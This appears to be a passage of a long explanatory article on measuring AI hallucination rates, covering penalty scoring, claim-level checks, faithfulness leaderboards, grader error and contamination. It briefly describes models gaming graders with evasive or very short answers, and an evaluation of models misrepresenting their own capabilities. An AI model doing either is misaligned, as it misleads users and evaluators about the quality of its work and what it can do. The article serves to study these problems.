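A tester can create the same incentive by rewarding abstentions instead. An abstention then earns t points, a correct answer earns 1 and an error earns 0. With t at 0.75, the model in the example would earn 0.75 points by abstaining and 0.6 on average by answering. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their experiment because it is easier to explain.

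Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that AI researchers state the scoring in the prompt, which they call an open rubric, and add penalties to the main existing tests instead of creating more specialised hallucination tests. The net score from the previous section has a penalty of 1, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the prompt doesn't state the penalty, the model's score partly depends on whether its usual level of caution suits that 50% threshold.

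### An experiment with four leading models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether an open rubric would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The method has a model answer each question twice, then asks the same model whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. They tried the method on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

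| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated: without → with check | Score at penalty 1, scoring stated: without → with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high place on an accuracy leaderboard would not use it. With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score.

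The published scores also show how many errors the check prevented. When the prompt did not state the scoring, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.43 at penalty 1 without the check and 0.52 with it. Subtracting these scores from its accuracy gives wrong answers on about 28% of questions without the check and 9% with it. The check therefore removed 19 wrong answers per 100 questions and 10 correct ones. It is worthwhile if an error does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. For the other three models this threshold is lower, between roughly a quarter and two fifths.

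These figures also show that the penalty accounts for most of the check's benefit. At penalty 1, the check improved all four models' scores even when the prompt did not mention the penalty. Stating the penalty in the prompt also raised the models' scores at penalty 1 without any check, by 3 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 20 for Grok 4.

Kalai and colleagues also report that the method helped when the stated penalty was zero. For example, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.73. But at that setting they used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained, so this result doesn't show that abstaining is compatible with high accuracy.

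Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too often.

### Do models follow a stated rule?

Several studies have found that models mostly don't adjust to the penalty stated in an open rubric, which makes the rubric less useful. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for each error on tests of school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is at least 99% likely to be right. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also found that leading models almost never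 abstained under extreme penalties.

The four models in the *Nature* experiment responded more. Kalai and colleagues offered credit for abstaining instead of announcing a penalty, but a small comparison suggested that this made little difference. The obscure questions in SimpleQA may better explain the stronger response, since many models already abstain on some of them.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the threshold number from the effect of the other wording. The main tests covered 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. This rose to 91% when Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain at least as often, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the added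 line and by 5.5 points without it.

In another test, Moon showed the models a candidate answer, its probability of being right and the threshold, so that they only had to compare two numbers. Their choices still barely changed with the threshold, averaging 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following the rule exactly). Small models may be worse at this than leading ones, and two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But neither abstained much more on its own answers when the threshold rose. A tester who finds a high abstention rate at one threshold therefore needs to try others before concluding that the model follows the rule.

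Models seem to use some information about their own confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that, in four models, a model's stated confidence helped predict whether it would abstain, even after accounting for a second measure of confidence. This fits Moon's results if models struggle mainly with applying the threshold.

A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model, with a program that estimates the probability that each answer is right and withholds answers that fall below the threshold. Moon's version answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. However, the developer has to adjust the program on questions with known answers so that it turns the model's confidence into a realistic probability. When Moon adjusted it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another at a threshold of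 0.75, it did worse than always abstaining.

The 2025 paper suggests that one model could be the best at every threshold if the prompt states the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues tested a similar idea by training a single model on a range of stated penalties. The model became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and it did not match the separate models trained for each penalty. The evidence so far favours choosing a level of caution during training or enforcing it with a separate program.

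### Real questions come without a scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could follow open rubrics perfectly and still guess when someone asks for Ines's phone number without stating one. Tests without a stated rule are closer to everyday use, and a tester could set the penalty for each question according to the harm an error would cause. But those harms are hard to measure. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less serious than misstating how much weight a lift can carry, and that overstating the limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student to study. The 2025 paper argues that a stated threshold, even an arbitrary one, at least gives every model the same task. That is a good reason to use open rubrics to compare models, but a weaker reason to use them to predict errors in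 ordinary conversations.

Grading answers only as correct, wrong or "I don't know" also leaves out other careful responses. A model could answer "sometime in autumn" instead of giving a date, write "I would guess", or ask which Ines Halvorsen the user means. The 2025 paper acknowledges that the three grades are a "false trichotomy", but argues that they are better than two grades that leave no room for doubt. Even when a model can use a search engine, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails.

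Some testers already use parts of the proposal. The net score on AA-Omniscience penalises errors, and Epoch AI tells models to guess on SimpleQA Verified, which is an open rubric with a threshold of zero. But Kalai and colleagues wanted the main tests to penalise errors, and those have changed only modestly. Avoiding hallucinations counts for only 5% of Artificial Analysis' overall ranking.

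## How are errors counted in long answers and document summaries?

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single grade gives little information about how much of it is wrong. Researchers split the answer into claims, each with one piece of information, and check them one at a time. If the answer is a summary of a document, they check the claims against that document rather than outside sources.

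### Splitting an answer into claims

Suppose a model writes: "Ines Halvorsen, a gifted engineer, was born in Bergen in 1984 and works for a shipping company." A tester scores the sentence in five steps:

1. Split it into claims: Ines is an engineer, she is gifted, she was born in Bergen, she was born in 1984, and she works for a shipping company.
2. Drop claims that nobody can check, such as "she is gifted".
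3. Look for evidence on the other four.
4. Mark each one as supported or unsupported. Here, the evidence supports all of them except the year of birth.
5. Divide the supported claims by the claims checked, which gives 3/4, or 75%.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, made this approach into a standard test. They asked three systems to write biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. An early OpenAI model, InstructGPT, drafted the lists of claims, and paid workers corrected them. Other workers then marked each claim as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. Each biography's score is:

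score = supported claims / all claims

A system's FActScore is its average score across the biographies it wrote, excluding people for whom it abstained. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity, which uses a search engine, 71.5%. Splitting sentences mattered because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences contained both supported and unsupported information.

The treatment of irrelevant claims also affects the scores. Workers were instructed to remove these claims without checking them, but the published scores match the published counts only if irrelevant claims stay in the denominator. For Perplexity, 64.9% of the total were supported claims, 11.1% were unsupported, 14.8% were irrelevant, and the rest were abstentions. Dividing 64.9 by the sum of the three claim percentages gives the published score of about 71%. Excluding the irrelevant claims, which Perplexity often copied from search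 results, would raise it to about 85%.

An unsupported claim is not always false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims and found that 13 each contradicted a single sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven could be identified as unsupported only by reading a whole page, often because Wikipedia didn't mention something it would be expected to. One of these claims was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity, which may well be true. Three of the 30 were mistakes by the workers.

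ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects of the biographies became more obscure, which fits the theory that models often get rarely mentioned facts wrong. All three systems also made more errors towards the end of a biography, which a test with only short questions would miss. Min and colleagues suggest that this happens because common facts, such as nationality, tend to come first, and because early errors lead to later ones.

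### Correcting for short answers

A model can get a high FActScore by writing very little. A biography with three claims, all supported, scores 100%, while one with 38 supported claims and two unsupported ones scores 95%. Min and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of claims with the score. In their automated test, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT made 37.

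The FActScore software also penalises very short answers. If an answer has n claims and n is less than 10, the software multiplies the answer's score by e^(1 − 10/n). An answer with five claims, all supported, therefore scores 37%.

In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues released LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers, and SAFE, a program that checks the answers with Google. In SAFE, a language model splits each answer into claims that make sense on their own. For each claim, the model runs five searches, using the results of each to write the next query, and then decides whether the results support the claim.

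LongFact's main score, F1@K, includes a correction for length. With S for the number of supported claims, N for the number of unsupported ones and K for the number of supported claims that a good answer should contain, it combines two quantities:

- precision = S / (S + N)
- recall = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*HalluLens* (2025) notes that K comes from the length that people prefer. *FactAlign* (2024) used a K of 100, so an answer with 40 supported claims and no errors has 100% precision and 40% recall, which gives a score of 57%. An answer with 90 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones scores 90%. The measure rewards useful detail, but it isn't a hallucination rate, and neither is the F-score for short questions.

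SAFE reads only the short extracts on a page of search results. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard* that SAFE can therefore mark a true claim as unsupported when the evidence is in a table or footnote further down the linked web page. They also report that LongFact has become too easy, with hallucination rates down to around 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models even without web access. They attribute this to such tests using topics that the web usually covers well.

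### The share of claims and the share of answers

The same errors can produce very different rates depending on whether the tester counts claims or whole answers. Suppose a model gives ten answers of 20 claims each, and four of the 200 claims are false. The claim error rate is 2%, but the share of answers containing an error is 10% if all four false claims are in one answer and 40% if they are in four different answers.

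If each of the 20 claims in an answer independently had a 2% chance of being false, the expected share of answers with at least one error would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. Real errors often cluster, because one mistake leads to another or because the model has little information about the whole topic. At the same claim error rate, clustering lowers the share of answers with an error.

OpenAI publishes both rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and a model grader with web access. It counted the share of claims with a factual error and the share of responses with at least one major factual error. Aigazine, a news site, gives these figures from the card:

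| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Although the response rate covers only major errors, it is about six or seven times the claim rate for each model. Someone who relies on every part of an answer needs the response rate. The claim rate is more useful to someone who wants to know how likely a particular statement is to be wrong.

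The system card describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with its predecessors or slightly better, while OpenAI's launch announcement said responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. The two descriptions are compatible, because a fall from 8.8% to 5.8% is only three percentage points but removes about a third of the faulty responses.

Press coverage often leaves out the denominator. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that cites Mashable, gives the same model an average of "10.9% hallucinations" and a lower figure with web browsing. The 10.9% is probably the share of responses with an error when the model can't search the web, since it is far above any claim rate in the table. A reader could easily think one statement in nine is false.

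The error rates per claim and per response can also improve by very different amounts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

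If the 23% refers to a fall in the claim error rate, a calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the older model makes 20 claims per response and gets 2% of them wrong, with each error independent of the others. About 33.2% of its responses contain an error. If the newer model makes 25 claims per response and gets 1.54% of them wrong, about 32.2% of its responses contain an error, a relative fall of only 3%. The newer model gives users more correct information, but its responses are almost as likely to contain a mistake.

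Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, adds that prompts taken from conversations in which older models failed should slightly favour any new model. A new model with the same overall error rate would make some of its errors on prompts that aren't in the test.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for a faster model released in May 2026, describes three sets of prompts: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations with errors that users had reported, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI warns that the results do not show how often errors occur in everyday use. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on the medical, legal and financial questions, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on the conversations that users had flagged. Both figures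 compare numbers of false claims, so they don't show how much less often a user receives an answer with an error.

### Errors over a conversation

HalluHard measures errors in conversations. Fan and colleagues wrote or collected 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the tested model answers, a second model plays the user and writes a follow-up question based on the conversation. Each conversation has three questions and three answers. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims, except in programming conversations.

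The grading program takes up to five claims from each answer and searches for the cited source. It can open full web pages and PDFs, and it keeps searching until it has enough evidence or has made five rounds of searches. A model grader then checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check is a hallucination:

hallucination rate = hallucinated claims / claims extracted and checked

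In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but said the test covers facts that change over time. The paper requires facts that do not change, so the claim failed the second check.

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |

These averages combine two kinds of rate. Fan and colleagues count claims for law, research and medicine, but whole responses for programming, because a grader can't tell from one line of code whether the model defined a function elsewhere in its answer. Without search, Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 84.0% on research questions and 25.7% on programming, so its average of 60.0% describes neither task well.

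A true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, so the high rates don't mean that most of what the models wrote was false. A model without web access has to recall both the fact and a document that contains it, which is much harder than recalling the fact alone. The test is therefore more relevant to people who use citations, such as lawyers and researchers, than to someone asking a casual question.

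For the subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Each new answer depends on the earlier ones, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. In programming conversations, rates fell. Fan and colleagues explain that these conversations start with a broad request and then narrow to a specific function or bug, which gives the model fewer opportunities to invent things.

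More reasoning before answering helped only some models. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three settings tested. Both models also cited more sources at higher settings, which gave them more chances to make an error.

### Checking an answer against a supplied document

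In a faithfulness test, the supplied document is the only source of truth, so the tester doesn't need to search the web for evidence.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 1,719 prompts, about half of them private so that developers can't train on them. Contractors chose web documents on finance, technology, retail, medicine and law, and wrote a request for each one, such as to summarise or explain it. The documents average 2,500 tokens and can be as long as 32,000. The contractors avoided tasks that need expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so that mistakes would mostly reflect poor use of the document.

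The test scores whole responses, and a response passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support. This makes the scores look low. If a response has 20 claims and errors are independent, an error rate of 1.8% per claim lowers the pass rate to about 70%.

Three models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, graded responses in the first version, and the final score was the average of their scores. Jacovi and colleagues used several graders because models rated their own responses about 3% higher than those of other models. The second version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, keeps the prompts but uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as graders, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

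A model could pass by saying almost nothing. Asked why a company's third-quarter revenue fell, it could reply that the company "faced challenges". The document supports that reply, but it doesn't answer the question. The graders therefore also judge whether each response addresses the request, and a response counts as inaccurate if it doesn't. In the first version, all three graders had to agree before a response failed for this reason. Failing these responses lowered final scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

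In the December 2025 results for the second version, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9%, GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%. The margins of error are about two or three points, so the test can't reliably rank the three models that scored between 69% and 70%.

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from business documents, has run a leaderboard for summaries since 2023. It grades them with the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), a program trained to detect text that a source doesn't support. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that HHEM flags, so the leaderboard also counts whole responses.

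The first set of documents became too easy for its scores to separate the best models. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports hallucination rates on this set of 1.4% for GPT-5 and 1.49% for GPT-4o. With about 1,000 documents, the difference of 0.09 percentage points is about one summary. The 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from roughly 0.7% to 2.1%, so these results don't show which of the two models hallucinates less.

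Vectara then introduced a harder set to test models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Plushcap reports that the set has more than 7,700 articles, including some on law, medicine and finance. DEV.co, which describes the leaderboard as updated in May 2026, gives their lengths as 50 to 24,000 words. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but prevents outsiders from repeating the test. A rate of 1.4% on the old set can't be used as a baseline for the new one because the documents and the instructions to the models both changed.

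Vectara publishes the share of documents each model summarised and the average length of its summaries alongside its hallucination rate. These figures can help readers spot a model that achieves a low rate by declining difficult documents or writing one safe sentence. FACTS Grounding accounts for evasive answers in the score itself, which is more convenient but hides how often a model was evasive and how often it was wrong.

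Vectara has built a second leaderboard, partly because existing detection methods are limited. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes the grader, FaithJudge, a general language model that receives examples of hallucinations that people have marked. This leaderboard covers summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data, such as tables.

### Documents, memory and web search

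*The FACTS Leaderboard* includes results for the same models on three tasks: answering from a supplied document, answering short questions from memory, and answering short questions with a search engine.

| Model | Supplied document | Memory | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
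| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% | 67.9% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% |

The scores are comparable within a column but not across a row, because the document task requires every claim in a long response to be supported, while the other two tasks require one right answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash did as well as Gemini 3 Pro with a document, but got fewer than half as many questions right from memory. A model with limited knowledge can do well with a document because the facts are in the text, and the model mainly has to read it accurately and add nothing. Of the 15 models tested, OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth from memory but second to last with a document.

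GPT-5 mini had the lowest memory score in the table, but it declined 67.6% of the questions and got only about 16% wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 5.1% and got about 64% wrong.

Fan and colleagues found a similar difference when they asked models short questions about real but obscure research papers and artworks, and about invented ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and more likely to hallucinate about the real ones. They suggest that a model has usually processed some text about an obscure item, which makes it more likely to guess. If so, a test that uses only invented names would underestimate how often a model makes things up about private people.

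When a model can search the web, a test measures how well it chooses search terms, picks a reliable page and reports the contents accurately, rather than how well it recalls the answer. The result also depends on the search engine, so the FACTS search test gave every model the same one, Brave Search. Many of its 1,884 questions need several steps. In one, the model has to identify three Olympic boxers and add up their birth years.

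Search removes most of the difficulty of simpler questions. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 Thinking scored 95.1% on SimpleQA with web access. Some of the test's questions are faulty, so it has little room left to measure improvement.

Search helps less when the model has to describe what a source contains. On HalluHard's research questions, Fan and colleagues counted incorrect references separately from claims that the cited source did not support:

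| Model | Incorrect references: without → with search | Unsupported content: without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |

With search, both models cited real sources more than 90% of the time, but about half of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims still went beyond what the source supported. Fan and colleagues note that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. GPT models cited research papers more often, while Claude models relied more on encyclopaedias. The gap between the two models with search may therefore be partly due to which sources they could read in full, rather than how carefully they read them.

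## How far can a published hallucination rate be trusted?

Even with a sensible denominator and plenty of questions, a published hallucination rate can be far from the true one. Graders make mistakes, answer keys contain errors, and models sometimes train on the test questions. The tested system may also differ from the one people use.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader's sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it flags as wrong. Its specificity is the share of right answers that it passes.

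Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and gets 500 wrong, a true error rate of 5%. A grader catches 90% of the wrong answers (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the correct ones (its specificity). It flags 450 of the 500 wrong answers and 475 of the 9,500 correct ones. The observed error rate is therefore 925/10,000, or 9.25%, almost twice the true rate, and more than half of the flagged answers are correct.

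With p for the true rate, q for the observed rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity:

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, p = (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 5%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

False alarms matter most when errors are rare. With this grader, a model that never made a mistake would have a measured error rate of 5%. The grader overstates true rates below one third and understates higher ones, so a true rate of 60% would be measured as 56%. It also makes improvements look smaller. If a developer halved the true rate from 5% to 2.5%, the measured rate would fall only from 9.25% to 7.1%.

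The problem is worse for long answers. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one claim in 18% of responses that contain 20 true claims and no false ones.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If people recheck 200 correct answers and find that the grader wrongly flagged 10, the 95% interval for specificity runs from about 92% to 98%. An observed rate of 9.25% could then mean a true rate anywhere from 1.5% to 8.2%. The formula also assumes that the grader is equally accurate on every model's answers, which may not be true if it grades related models more leniently.

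A tester can avoid some of these assumptions by having people recheck random samples of both flagged and unflagged answers from the model under test. In the example, they would find that about 49% of the flagged answers and 0.6% of the unflagged ones were wrong. Weighting each share by the size of its group gives the true rate of 5%.

### How accurate are real graders?

Graders do fairly well on short answers. In the check of SimpleQA described earlier, the grader wrongly failed 15 answers out of 1,000, which implies a specificity of about 98.5%. For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because its marks were closer to human marks than those of three other models, including GPT-5. They also ran the test ten times on a sample of models, and the net scores barely changed. But repeating a test can't reveal a consistent mistake, because a grader that misgrades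 a certain kind of answer will probably do so every time.

Grading is harder when errors are rare and the answers are ordinary conversations. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI discounts an apparent increase in fabricated facts, partly because the model that flags them has lower precision, so more of its flags are false alarms. If only 0.1% of answers contained a fabrication, just 2% of the answers flagged by the grader in the example above would contain one.

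In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, tested language models as graders, using biographies of himself. He asked 29 models by his count (his results table lists 33) for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the responses himself. Some gave the wrong year for his PhD, and others invented awards or named the wrong supervisor. He then gave five models the biographies and a list of the false statements he had found, and asked which of them appeared in each biography.

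He scored these graders with F1, which combines precision and recall using the same formula as LongFact's F1@K. Here, precision is the share of flags that were real errors, and recall means the same as sensitivity.

The last column below, recall divided by precision, shows how many errors each grader would report for every 100 that exist.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | F1 | Flags per 100 real errors |
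|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 134 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 135 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 128 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 89 |

Only Gemini 3 Pro reached an F1 of 0.93. Claude Opus 4.5 caught more of the errors but would have overstated their number by 28%. Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the right total, but only because its many false alarms roughly offset the errors it missed. The published figures are consistent with a total of 88 errors for the three newer graders and 100 for the two older ones, so the five graders may not have marked the same biographies.

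An F1 score can't replace sensitivity and specificity in the correction, because it depends on how common errors are. The grader in the worked example has an F1 of 0.63 when 5% of answers are wrong and 0.92 when half are. A grader that scores well on biographies full of mistakes may therefore score much lower on a model that makes few. These graders also had an easier task than most, because they already had a list of the falsehoods. Monperrus notes that this method can't detect falsehoods that aren't on the list.

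### What can a test about one person show?

Monperrus could recognise false details that no public source contradicts, an advantage over tests that rely on web pages. He also argues that he is more typical of the people users ask about than a celebrity is. But a professor with many publications is easier for a model to describe than most private people. He has no known namesakes, so the test can't measure how often models confuse people who share a name.

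Thirteen models made no errors, which Monperrus takes as evidence that accurate models are achievable. The evidence is weak because each model wrote only one biography. If a biography contains 20 independent claims and no errors, the Wilson interval for the model's claim error rate still extends to 16%.

The ranking also counts errors without adjusting for response length. The longest response, from gpt-oss-20b, had at least ten errors and was eight times as long as the shortest, from GPT-5 nano, which had none. Some of the models without errors may also have declined to give details, since Monperrus lists six of them among those that used first-person phrases such as "I don't have".

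### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

A perfect grader will still mark a right answer wrong if the answer key is wrong. Comparing the grader's marks with those of people who use the same key won't reveal the problem, so someone has to research a sample of the questions again. A faulty key can also reward wrong answers. If GPT-5 misread a source while writing a question for AA-Omniscience, a related model might make the same mistake and get a point for it.

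Publishing the questions lets outsiders find such faults, but it also makes contamination more likely. A test is contaminated if its questions and answers have entered a model's training data. The model can then reproduce the answers, which lowers its measured error rate without making it more accurate on other questions.

Many testers therefore keep some or all of their questions private. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, it compared the net scores of 86 models on public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991, where 1 means that the two sets of scores lie exactly on a straight line. On average, models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

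The correlation alone would not rule out contamination, because it would be the same if every model had gained ten points on the public questions by training on them. The average difference is more informative, because widespread contamination should have raised the public scores, and they were slightly lower.

A single contaminated model could still go unnoticed in the average, because a ten-point advantage for one model out of 86 would change the average difference by only about 0.1 points. A reader would need to check that model's own two scores. If Artificial Analysis had only just released those public questions, none of the 86 models could have trained on them, and the close match would show only that the public questions are a fair sample of the whole test. The match also doesn't show whether the answer key or the marking is right, because both sets come from the same process and have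 the same grader.

A private question also becomes less private each time a tester sends it to a company's model. Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its private questions on the model for this reason. Testers with private hallucination questions must likewise either let Anthropic keep those questions for 30 days or leave the model untested on them.

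### Which system gave the answers?

Many models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.2 a net score of 67 at its "Max" setting, 65 at "Xhigh" and 64 at "High". Access to a search engine can matter far more. It halved the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 on HalluHard.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 post announcing the model, reports the best score across all effort settings for each test, so there may be no single setting that produces all of those results. OpenAI ran the tests in its research environment or through its API, and it warns that outputs in ChatGPT may differ slightly.

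Published scores sometimes include answers from a second model. Anthropic's safety filters for Claude Fable 5 blocked prompts that they classified as being about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered these prompts instead. Testers who used the developer interface received a refusal, and could choose to send the prompt to Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, and that the published scores combined both models' answers. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5's accuracy on a graduate-level science test was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked prompts and 55.56% when refusals were counted as failures.

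Refusals lower a hallucination rate when the tester counts them as abstentions, because a refusal is not a false answer. Suppose filters block 80 of 1,000 questions. The main model gets 92 of the other 920 wrong, and a fallback model gets 20 of the blocked 80 wrong. The error rate is 11.2% if the tester includes the fallback answers, 10% if the tester leaves out the blocked questions, and 9.2% if the tester counts them as abstentions.

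Artificial Analysis labels its results for Fable 5.2 "Default Fallback", so they probably describe a combination of models too. Measuring the combination is reasonable, since users of the default service get the same one. But to judge Fable 5.2 itself, a reader needs to know what share of the answers came from the other model.

### OpenAI's internal hallucination test

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included a rate from an "internal hallucination benchmark". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the page to show how the figures changed for Fortune's readers:

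| Version of the post | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| First published, 3 September | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| Later that afternoon | 2% | 9.4% |
| By the evening of 4 September | 4.2% | 12.2% |

The older model's rate was about three times Astra's in the first version and nearly five times in the second. OpenAI told Fortune that most test results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version and test run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. But a variation of a few points is about as large as a rate of 4.2%.

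Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the model's system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Knowing that number would help readers judge whether chance could explain the change. With 300 items, the 95% interval around 4.2% would be 1.9% to 6.5%, which includes 2%. With 5,000 items, it would be 3.6% to 4.8%. Both models' rates fell and rose together, so a change in a shared part of the test, such as the grader or the items, seems a more likely explanation than chance.

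The criticism still holds for the revised card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one test of factual errors, based on conversations that users had flagged. It measures how often a response contains any error and how often the model repeats the error the user reported. OpenAI says that Astra makes "substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings, but the description doesn't give the number of conversations or name the grader. The card's change log, which runs to 29 September, lists corrected health scores and new appendices but no change to this section. One appendix repeats the test for two smaller models, again without the number of conversations.

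The 4.2% may not measure factual errors. OpenAI lists it under "Alignment", and the same part of the post describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent what it can do. Since 12.2% is 2.9 times 4.2%, this may well be the same test. If so, the figure measures how often Astra makes false claims about its own abilities, and is little help in judging its answers about a birthday or phone number. The system card has two tests of similar behaviour, one on coding and one with a broken search tool, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rates on them were four and ten times Astra's, so neither seems to be the source of the figure.

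OpenAI still gave the rates as 4.2% and 12.2% in the 10 September version of the post. A footnote in that version attributes a disputed cybersecurity score to a limit on the number of steps the model could take, but none explains the changes to the hallucination rate.

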